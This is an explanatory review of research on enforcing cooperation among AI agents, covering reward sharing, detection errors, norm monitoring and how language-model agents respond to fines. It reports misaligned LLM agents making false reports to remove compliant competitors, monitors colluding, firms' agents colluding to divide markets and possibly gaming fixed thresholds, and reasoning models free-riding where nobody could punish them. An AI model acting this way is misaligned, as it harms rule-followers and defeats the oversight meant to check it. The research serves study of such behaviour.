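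Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns in the game, it ends up with

$$r'_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep with cooperation still being the best choice whatever the others do. The lower the level, the more they have to share with each other.

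Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the orchard's. Overpicking gains a picker 1 and costs its neighbour 3. The picker keeps $s$ of its own gain and bears $1-s$ of its neighbour's loss, so holding back is better when

$$3(1-s)>s$$

which means that $s$ has to be below 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the picker is indifferent. For example, if its neighbour holds back, it gets $0.75\times3+0.25\times3=3$ by doing the same and $0.75\times4=3$ by overpicking. If both keep 70%, overpicking gives it 2.8 and holding back still gives it 3. Each passes on 30% of its harvest and receives the same amount from the other, so neither loses by sharing.

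Sharing has to increase with the size of the group if each picker's restraint benefits everyone a little. With three pickers, a picker that overpicks lowers each of the others' rewards by 1.5, and the self-interest level falls to 3/5. The same calculation gives 1/4 for ten pickers. Willis and colleagues show that more selective sharing can avoid this. If three pickers stand in a ring and each one's restraint benefits only one neighbour, each can keep 3/4 of its reward and give the rest to the picker whose restraint benefits it.

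An owner may still refuse to sign if they expect the other agent to give way anyway. In the game of chicken, where being exploited is better than mutual defection, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4, but it would get 3 under the sharing agreement. Willis and colleagues also require a binding agreement and rewards that agents can transfer and value equally. They suggest enforcing the agreement through legal contracts, self-executing programs or concern for reputation.

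Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents to be selfish, then made them share more and more of their rewards until the group's total stopped improving. In one game with seven agents, they repeated the training five times and obtained these totals:

| Share kept | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
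|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
| 22% | 524 | 30 |

The self-interest level is therefore about 29% by their test, although the true threshold could be between 29% and 33%. An owner would have to promise to give away about 71% of its agent's reward and trust six other owners to do the same. If one owner secretly kept all of its agent's reward, it would still receive a share of everyone else's.

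Reward sharing also cannot enforce every rule. It gives agents an incentive to raise the group's total reward, so it supports a rule only if the rule raises that total. In Sun and colleagues' quota experiment, overpicking slightly raised the total, so even five pickers who shared everything equally would do better to let one of them break the quota. Contracts that maximise the total reward have the same limitation. The pickers might agree to allow the violation and divide the extra apples.

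### Adopting a new reward alone in an energy market

Contracts and reward sharing require an agreement, but some reward functions may benefit an owner who adopts them even if no one else does. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) considers households that let software agents decide when to run their appliances. Electricity costs more when many households use it at once.

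In one example, two households prefer to run the same kind of appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, both electricity bills fall to $250, but the household that waits suffers an inconvenience worth $300. Waiting therefore costs it $550 in total, so neither household wants to wait. If they took turns waiting, each would average $400.

Perera and colleagues reduce this to a game between two households. Each has a cost of 1 if both run their appliances at the preferred time. If only one shifts to another time, it has a cost of $1+p$ and the other has none, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. The households can take turns by copying each other's previous choice, if only one of them shifts in the first round. The household that shifts first benefits from this only if the probability $\delta$ that the game continues for another round is greater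 than $p$.

Even when turn-taking is worthwhile, agents may not learn it. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.51$, simulated populations mostly kept to the preferred time. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the agents' training reward. An agent receives the bonus if it has given up some of its own advantage to reduce others' costs, and if both its own costs and the population's are below their recent averages. It can check these conditions using total demand and prices, without information about individual neighbours. With the bonus, the populations learned to take turns at the same value of $\delta$, which cut average costs by about 25%. The bonus left the main equilibria in place but changed which one the agents reached.

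When only one of the two populations had the bonus, both had lower costs than when neither had it. Perera and colleagues conclude that an owner can benefit from adopting the new reward even if others do not. But non-adopters gained more when the game was likely to end soon, because adopters were more likely to move first.

The formulas in the paper show how unequal the benefit can be. The agent that moves first pays $1+p$ in the first round, the third, the fifth and so on, and the other pays it in the rounds between. The average costs, which give more weight to early rounds, are

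$$\text{first to move: }\frac{1+p}{1+\delta},\qquad\text{second to move: }\frac{\delta(1+p)}{1+\delta}$$

With $p=0.5$, this gives the following costs, compared with 1 for each agent if they do not take turns.

| Probability of another round | First to move | Second to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In a short game, an agent that adopts the new reward and moves first saves less than 1%, while its neighbour saves almost half. Both are better off, but each would prefer the other to adopt it. In a long game they benefit almost equally, so it matters much less which one adopts it.

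This scheme needs no contract, punishment or agreement between owners. It relies on every household paying a price that rises with demand, and on neighbours that learn to take their turn. If an adopter moved in the first round and then gave up against a household that never moves, its average cost would be about 1.25 when $\delta$ is 0.51, a quarter more than if it had never tried. When $\delta$ is 0.95, the attempt would raise its average cost by only 2.5%.

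The evidence for adopting alone comes from the simplified game, where agents could use only three strategies. Perera and colleagues also tested the bonus with reinforcement learning in a fuller simulation of appliance scheduling. The two agents learned to take turns, but both had the bonus. Adopters in the game also fare better than boycotters in the orchard. A household that moves its appliance lowers its neighbour's bill immediately and can expect the neighbour to return the favour, while a boycotter keeps losing apples until a violator changes its behaviour.

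## Can violations be recognised, and can penalties be misused?

The households in Perera and colleagues' energy market only need to know the price of electricity. A boycott, a fine or a contract needs more information, because somebody has to identify the violators. Sun and colleagues could do this in their quota experiment by counting apples. They leave open how detection errors would affect a boycott, but their harvest figures allow a rough answer.

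### How reliable a detector has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector catches a violator in a given episode. Let $G$ be what the violator gains, compared with complying, if it escapes, and $L$ what it loses if the others boycott it. Breaking the rule is a losing strategy on average when

$$pL>(1-p)G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

In the quota experiment, the violator gained 78.6 apples per episode without a boycott. At a boycotting ratio of 1, it lost 93.0, so detection has to succeed more than $78.6/171.6$ of the time, or about 46%, for violating to be unprofitable on average. At a ratio of 2, the loss rose to 166.7, which lowers the minimum detection rate to about 32%. The table applies the same calculation to the other experiments.

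| | Gain without a boycott | Loss under a boycott | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quota, ratio 1** | 78.6 | 93.0 | 46% |
| **Quota, ratio 2** | 78.6 | 166.7 | 32% |
| **Greed, ratio 1.5** | 222.8 | 17.6 | 93% |
| **Greed, ratio 2** | 222.8 | 27.6 | 89% |
| **Ten pickers, ratio 2, second violator present** | 166.8 | 5.3 | 97% |

A detector that missed half the violations would be good enough for the quota at a ratio of 1. The greed rule needs a much more reliable detector, because the strong picker gained a lot by breaking it and the boycott left that picker only slightly worse off than if it had complied. This is also the rule that needs a trained classifier. A longer record of an agent's rewards makes the classifier more accurate, but waiting for one gives a violator more time before the boycott begins.

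The calculation assumes that each episode has either a full boycott or none. In practice, a boycott might start late or stop by mistake. The boycotters in the quota experiment also learned from labels that were always right. With unreliable labels, they might have learned a weaker boycott.

False alarms reduce deterrence too, because they make complying less attractive. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a compliant agent with probability $q$, and a boycott takes as many apples from an innocent picker as from a violator. The condition then becomes

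$$p-q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

At a ratio of 1 in the quota experiment, a detector that caught 60% of violators but also flagged 20% of compliant pickers would fail, because the difference is 40 percentage points and the boycott needs 46. In the greed experiment, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time in each direction would have a difference of 90 points, which is barely enough at a ratio of 2 and too little at a ratio of 1.5.

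### When most of the accused are innocent

An error rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many agents are breaking the rule. Take 100 agents and a detector that misses 5% of violators and flags 5% of compliant agents. On average, it produces these results:

| Violators among 100 agents | Violators flagged | Compliant agents flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
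| 20 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 72% |

The detector works equally well in both rows, but the second row has fewer violators to find and more compliant agents who could be wrongly flagged. When a rule succeeds in raising compliance, a larger share of flagged agents are therefore innocent, and if everyone complied, all of them would be.

False alarms matter more for a boycott than for a fixed fine because the boycotting reward averages over all flagged agents. They therefore weaken the incentive to obstruct the real violators, just as additional violators do. With nearly seven flagged agents, a ratio of 2 gives boycotters only as much incentive to obstruct each one as a ratio of about 0.3 would with a single violator.

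The boycott would also never end. Owners might accept a temporary loss to stop a violation, but the other agents would keep giving up part of their harvest to obstruct about five innocent agents even after the last violator had reformed.

A second check would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Requiring both checks to agree would catch about 90% of violators and flag only 0.25% of compliant agents. With two violators, the share of flagged agents that are innocent would fall from 72% to about 12%. But unrelated errors are hard to arrange, because any classifier that looks at harvests may mistake an honest picker that collects apples unusually fast for a greedy one.

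### Why perfect enforcement undermines itself

Checking also takes effort, so agents need a reason to do it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a system in which agents monitor one another. Its example is a website where some posts break a rule, such as a ban on copyrighted images. An agent gains 1 unit of utility from posting and loses a smaller amount when it checks another agent's post.

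An agent pays one token to post and earns tokens by finding bad posts, which the system discards before they appear. Tokens are useful only for posting, so agents volunteer to check posts when they run low on tokens. The scheme avoids fines because an agent in an open system could escape them by leaving and returning under a new name. A newcomer starts with no tokens, so an agent can't get free posts by changing its name.

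The result depends on why agents break the rule. Suppose first that they do so by accident, and that a fixed share $b$ of posts is bad. The reward for finding a bad post is $1/b$ tokens, so a check earns one token on average. If one post in five is bad, the reward is five tokens. Randomly chosen agents receive the posting fees and pay the rewards, which keeps the number of tokens constant. Alechina and colleagues proved that this system has an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and no bad post gets through. Accidents continue however closely agents monitor, so monitors always have bad posts to find.

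Suppose agents choose whether to break the rule, and a bad post is worth $\kappa > 1$ to its author. Perfect enforcement then cannot be an equilibrium. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. But monitors earn tokens only by finding bad posts, so they would stop checking, and bad posts would become profitable again.

The system can still make violations rare by waiting until an agent has submitted a post and then having it checked with probability $1-1/\kappa$. If a bad post is worth $\kappa = 2$, the system has half of all posts checked. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as a good post.

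Agents are now indifferent between good and bad posts, and the designer uses this to hold bad submissions at a tolerable rate $\beta^*$. If the observed rate is $\beta$, the system checks a share of posts equal to

$$1-\frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}$$

With a target of 1% and $\kappa=2$, the system checks 50% of posts when the rate of bad posts is on target and 75% when it rises to 2%. It pays 100 tokens for each bad post found, so a check earns one token on average. The designer can choose any target above zero, but some agents have to keep breaking the rule for the monitors to earn anything.

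Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse avoids this problem because its designer programs the punishers to stay ready to punish even when nobody breaks the rule. Self-interested monitors, however, need continuing pay. A planner could pay them for every check, whether or not they found anything, but would then have to make sure they had really looked.

The equilibria in these proofs are approximate (an agent could gain only a tiny amount by changing its behaviour) and require many patient agents. In simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one with as few as 1,000 agents. The proofs also assume that a check always detects a violation if there is one, and produces evidence that anyone can verify immediately. A quota on apples could meet this standard if baskets were visible, but a rule about training rewards could not, because the evidence is a pattern in an agent's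 harvests that its owner could dispute.

Monitors might also collude. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a coalition whose members volunteer as monitors and then ignore one another's violations. In a system of 1,000 agents, a member of a 50-agent coalition would have about a 4.9% chance of being monitored by another member, well above a target violation rate of 1%. If three randomly chosen monitors all had to approve a post, the chance that all three belonged to the coalition would be about 0.01%, but checking would take roughly three times as much work.

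### When agents misuse reports

In Alechina and colleagues' system, an agent gains nothing by falsely accusing another, because the evidence would not support the accusation. False accusations are a greater danger when recognising a violation requires judgement.

Ye and Steinhardt tested this with language-model agents in three simulated settings, where the agents marketed products on social media, competed for users as chatbots, or fished a shared lake. Each setting had written rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and an agent the system removed earned nothing more.

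Half the agents in each population were meant to follow the rules and half were misaligned. The researchers produced the misaligned agents in four ways, once by training a model on harmful examples unrelated to the simulation and three times by giving it increasingly hostile instructions. They ran each of the twelve combinations of setting and misalignment with eight random seeds, for up to 15 rounds. The first two settings had between 16 and 64 agents, and the lake had between 4 and 20.

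Misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement to harm compliant competitors, even when they had been neither trained nor instructed to do so. The lake was a partial exception, since agents misaligned through training made mostly accurate reports there. Ye and Steinhardt explain that overfishing by one agent leaves fewer fish for the others, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real culprit. In the other two settings, an agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not.

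The researchers compared five ways of handling reports. They scored each method on how well it removes violators while sparing compliant agents. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table summarises each method's scores across the twelve combinations.

| What happens after a report | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The system removes the accused** | 0.74 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
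| **A small language model checks the report first** | 0.92 | 2.17 | 5.07 |
| **The model checks, and a false report removes the accuser** | 0.72 | 3.03 | 6.83 |
| **The accuser's reliability affects whether the model checks** | 1.25 | 2.58 | 7.65 |
| **The same, with escalating penalties for false reports** | 1.77 | 2.76 | 4.47 |

The last two methods estimate each agent's reliability from its record. If the checking model has confirmed $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the simpler version sets

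$$\text{reliability}=\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When agents report another agent, the system adds up the reporters' reliabilities and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to make the same accusation.

This version is weak because an agent can make up for false reports with accurate ones. After ten confirmed reports and five rejected ones, its reliability is $12/18$, the same as a newcomer's. The escalating version counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. Five false reports then add 45 to the denominator instead of 5, and the agent's reliability falls to $12/58$, or about 0.21. It would need 90 confirmed reports in total to return to $2/3$.

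Escalation improved the score in 10 of the 12 combinations. It separates habitual false accusers from agents that make an occasional mistake. The stricter method, which removes an accuser after a single false report, cannot make that distinction. It sometimes removed compliant agents for honest errors or because the checking model was wrong, and it did worse than random removal with chatbots that were misaligned through training. The reliability methods never remove an agent for a false report. They only reduce its influence and rely on other agents' reports to expose its violations.

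The strict method nevertheless had the highest average score, because it did very well against agents with openly hostile instructions, which made many false reports. Escalating penalties were more consistent. They came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so they suit a designer who does not know what kind of misaligned agent to expect. In 8 of the 12, they also needed less checking than the method that checked every report.

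Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. The escalating method scored 2.76 with eight random seeds, but 3.40 in a separate test of the same setting with only four. Some agents may also have been misclassified as violators or non-violators. A language model labelled which agents had broken the rules, and its labels matched those of a more expensive model about 81–89% of the time. When the labels differed, the first model had more often missed a violation than flagged one that hadn't occurred.

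The scores measure which agents each method removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Removal was also permanent, but in an open system an agent with a reliability of 0.21 could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. Escalating penalties therefore need identities that are hard to replace. Giving newcomers a lower starting reliability would discourage such returns, but it would also make the system slower to act on honest newcomers' reports.

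### Enforcing a rule that protects nobody

Agents can accurately enforce a rule that has no direct benefit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that such a rule can sometimes help, because it gives agents practice at enforcement.

A 2021 manuscript of *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* describes an experiment in which eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, reducing the value of every later berry to 1. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which berry had harmed it.

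Agents could punish one another with a beam that reduced the target's reward by 35 and the user's by 20. In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that then punished it gained 15 instead of losing 20.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In groups with a taboo, agents quickly stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at punishing marked ones, and finally learned to avoid the taboo berry. Mistaken punishment faded because the punisher lost 20 reward each time and the marks were always correct. By contrast, Ye and Steinhardt's simplest method did not penalise false reports or check whether reports were true.

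A third set of groups also had a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents broke this rule often at first, which gave the others more chances to practise punishing. These groups then learned to avoid the poisonous berry better than groups with a taboo against that berry alone. Late in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

The benefit to the group's total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the extra taboo with 15 that had only the useful one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant advantage in only the third and fourth periods. They suggest that the losses from maintaining a pointless rule may have offset its benefit later on. The practice also depended on a generous reward for punishing that the experimenters built into the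 game.

The agents enforced both taboos in the same way. An agent punished for eating either the harmless or the poisonous berry lost 35, and its punisher gained 15. An observer who saw only reliable punishment and growing compliance could not have told which rule protected anyone. Vinitsky and colleagues saw a similar result when no experimenter chose the rule, as some groups of agents settled on a berry colour that no agent preferred.

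A boycott can also enforce a rule regardless of its purpose. Four pickers could agree that the fifth may take only one apple at a time while they take three. If they could reliably detect violations and penalise the fifth picker by more than it gained from breaking the rule, it would do best to comply.

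## Do language-model agents respond to changed incentives?

A penalty works only if something connects the loss to the agent's next decision. In Sun and colleagues' orchard, the learning algorithm made that connection. A picker that found fewer apples received a smaller reward, and training adjusted its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that determine how it acts. The developer of a language-model agent has usually fixed its weights before it starts work.

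### Three ways for a fine to arrive

Suppose a language model controls one of the pickers and is fined 1.5 apples whenever it overpicks. Its trainer could apply the fine during training by subtracting 1.5 from its reward for each violation, which would change its weights over many episodes. The picker might then hold back even when nobody mentions a fine. The small learners in the earlier experiments could learn about penalties only in this way, by incurring them repeatedly.

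The fine could also appear in the model's context, the text it reads before it acts, for example as a rule announcing the fine or a notice that the model has just paid one. The model's weights stay the same, but a warning can work before anyone has broken the rule. However, the model reads about the fine alongside its instructions, its notes and the rest of the situation, and the fine may have little influence on what it does. The effect may also disappear when the text is removed.

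The agent's owner may have to pay the fine, however the agent responds to it. An owner who keeps losing apples may rewrite the agent's instructions, retrain it or replace it.

### Payoffs written into the prompt

Some recent models follow stated payoffs very closely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) used a text game in which two agents each choose an option for their own case. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or discover the danger in its partner's case and pass on a warning, which reduces its reward by $k$.

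In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that helping always made the team succeed. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the agent received a share $\alpha$. Helping therefore earned the agent more than its own question when

$$\alpha-k>0.35$$

If helping cost 0.10, for example, the agent earned more by helping only if it received more than 45% of the benefit. Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three of the models helped when helping earned them slightly less than the alternative, the same, or slightly more.

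| | Helping earns 0.05 less | Helping earns the same | Helping earns 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| **Nemotron-3 Ultra** | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Changing the payoff by 0.1 was enough to move Sol and Nemotron from never helping to almost always helping. A planner could achieve this with a small subsidy, without retraining anything.

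Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, responded much less. Both helped more than half the time at every cost and share that Malenfant tried. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it made no mistakes when asked which choice paid more. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. Such an agent needs no incentive to help. But if it disregards its own payoff, a fine may not stop it from breaking a rule when it thinks it has a good reason.

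Claude Opus 4.8 also helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, but in only 14.8% of those just below the break-even point. It must therefore have helped more often at some larger losses. A planner that tested Opus only near the break-even point would have misjudged how often it helped elsewhere.

Fable 5's indifference to cost did not carry over to the full game, where a model controlled both agents and had to pass on the warnings itself. In that game, it investigated its partner's case 55.6% of the time when this was free, but only 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15. A model's response to a cost in one task may therefore be a poor guide to its response in another.

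The wording of a situation can matter as much as the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Of these scenarios, 490 were prisoner's dilemmas. When the researchers presented these as stories, about rival weapons programmes or pressure to recruit patients for a drug trial, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time. When they showed only the payoffs, this fell to almost zero. Both copies of Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated only 2% of the time even with the stories.

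Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also made many models act more selfishly. Across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the share of games with the best total outcome fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. This is a problem for fining such agents, because announcing a fine draws attention to the payoffs. A large enough fine should still deter a model that has started weighing payoffs, but one that is too small might make its behaviour worse than no fine would. Cobben and colleagues did not test this.

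### Groups that can punish their members

The experimenter set the payoffs in these games. When models have to penalise one another, whom they choose to punish matters as well as how they respond to punishment.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model chose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. In one of the groups, members could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

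The researchers ran the experiments between January and March 2025. They counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the group without sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 41.1% | 0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
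| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7.2% | 57.1% | 0.22 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51.4% | 52.4% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69.3% | 72.0% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, such as o1 and o3, struggle to cooperate. For o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, the rate of free-riding almost equals the rate of joining the group without sanctions, so another possible explanation is that they contributed where others could punish them and free-rode where nobody could. These rates are averages and cannot prove that the same decisions lie behind both, but the researchers also found that contributions and membership of the sanctioning group tended to rise and fall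 together. In one explanation, o1-mini reasoned that it should contribute nothing because its group had no means of enforcing cooperation.

If so, these models did respond to penalties, but they could avoid the penalties by joining the other group. An owner who can withdraw an agent from a system of fines can also avoid the fines.

Penalties seem to have had little to do with why the other models cooperated. GPT-4o-mini joined the group without sanctions 41% of the time and still never free-rode. GPT-4o nearly always joined the sanctioning group but almost never punished anyone there. People in the human experiment on which the study was based gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

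The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current reasoning models.

Agents had no way to avoid punishment in Teo's June 2026 study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Each token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. After seeing the contributions, an agent could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

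In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. The language models, which were all from the Qwen 2.5 family and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, contributed slightly less with punishment.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
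| **0.5 billion** | 9.78 | 9.53 | Little difference |
| **1.5 billion** | 12.99 | 10.79 | High contributors |
| **3 billion** | 11.45 | 9.12 | Little difference |
| **7 billion** | 15.56 | 13.59 | High contributors |
| **14 billion** | 12.47 | 10.29 | High contributors |
| **32 billion** | 8.01 | 7.50 | Low contributors |

At three of the six model sizes, the agents that contributed most received the most punishment. Contributing less is a sensible response to that, so the fall in contributions does not show that the models ignored penalties. The larger problem was that they punished the wrong agents. (Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents also turned enforcement against rule-followers, though in that case doing so removed competitors.) The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors, so it is a better test of how agents respond to penalties. Its contributions still fell by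 half a token.

The models may not have known why they were losing tokens. The contribution-stage prompts, printed in the appendix, show only what everyone contributed and what the agent earned. They do not mention punishment or list the points an agent has received, so an agent would have had to notice that its earnings were lower than its contributions implied and then work out why. The models also adapted poorly to events in general. In games without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

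Teo cautions that the pattern of punishment reversed between model sizes and changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. The software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read a model's decision, so the models may have punished more than was recorded. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models, and much stronger ones might punish and respond quite differently.

### A written ban and an enforced one

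The most direct comparison between a rule with penalties and a rule without them comes from a simulated-market experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026). Language models ran two competing firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. Earlier work had found that language models learn to do this without being told to collude and without communicating directly.

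The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the quantities they produced and enforced penalties. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm from the market. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. Each round, both firms read a notice with their current status, the conduct being monitored and advice on how to recover.

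The researchers ran each condition 90 times and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average grade, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| **Grok-4 Fast** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

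The other half of the runs paired two different models, with similar results. Enforcement reduced the average grade in all six line-ups. The written ban had no consistent effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

The models' weights never changed, so the firms must have responded to what they read. They could see up to 30 past rounds and keep notes for later rounds, so they could learn from a fine without further training. Reading about the penalties rarely prevented every offence. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run.

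This experiment tested several interventions together, so the notices alone might have accounted for some of the improvement. A version with notices but no fines would show how much. The program also monitored market concentration and specialisation, the same measures the researchers used to grade collusion. A firm could therefore have learned to keep both low while limiting competition in some other way. Total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, which suggests that enforcement affected more than these two measures, but the fines themselves account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

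Cobben and colleagues tested lighter measures, each a sentence or two added to a scenario, on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 30B. Without any addition, the models reached the best total outcome in 62% of games. A note that the other party had signed a binding contract raised this by 3 percentage points, and a recommendation from a trusted mediator raised it by 31. Messages, payments and penalties produced gains between these two.

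The largest gain came from the mediator's recommendation, which changed no payoffs. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would have ignored it. The penalty text threatened "substantial monetary penalties" without giving an amount, and it also told the model which action to take. Some of its effect may have come from that instruction rather than the threat.

Advice worked much better here than a written ban did in the simulated markets, perhaps because the tasks and most of the models were different. Cobben and colleagues' models made one decision each, while the firms watched their profits over many rounds and could see what collusion earned them.

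In the chicken scenarios, some of the additions backfired because the models did respond to incentives. Going straight is the best reply to an opponent that swerves. When each copy read that the other had contracted to swerve, both often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% of games. A simple message about the other's intentions raised the crash rate to 26%.

### The case for designing institutions

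The ICML 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should test models together with the rules they operate under. Agents that each behave well alone can still exhaust a shared resource or fail to coordinate, as Paliskara and colleagues' separate agents often did.

The paper focuses on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it does not call for more punishment. It distinguishes sanctions from the arrangements that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. It therefore treats incentives as one part of an institution, and contrasts institutions with the alignment of individual models.

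The experiments on punishment fit this argument but do not prove it. The firms in the simulated markets received warnings before fines, an explanation of their status and a way to recover, and they colluded less. Teo's agents punished one another anonymously, apparently without explanation, and did not contribute more as a result. But the two studies also used different models and games. The position paper proposes varying the enforcement method and the means of recovery across many settings, which would help separate these effects.

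A boycott would be especially hard for a language model to understand from its context. A fine can come with a notice, but a boycotted picker sees only that its harvest has fallen, which might be bad luck. The boycotters could tell it the reason, though Sun and colleagues' pickers had no means of doing so. An owner who cannot change a boycotting model's weights could put the boycott into its instructions by asking it to value a violator's losses as well as its own harvest. None of these studies tested either idea.

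### Training makes models pursue the reward

When rewards do change a language model's weights, the model can become as selfish as a small learner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards in three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. They became greedy in the other two games as well.

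One of these games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two agents divide a set of coins. Each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best by being honest and letting whoever values the coins more take them all. Models trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

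Piche and colleagues also trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected for the agent. The size of this surprise is the action's advantage, written $A^1_t$ for agent 1 at step $t$. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently, so agent 1 learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Suppose an action loses agent 1 half a point and gains the other agent one point, and $\beta\gamma$ is 1. If the sum is 2, the total is $-0.5+2=1.5$, and agent 1 learns to take the action. If the sum is −2, the total is −2.5, and agent 1 learns to avoid it.

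The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

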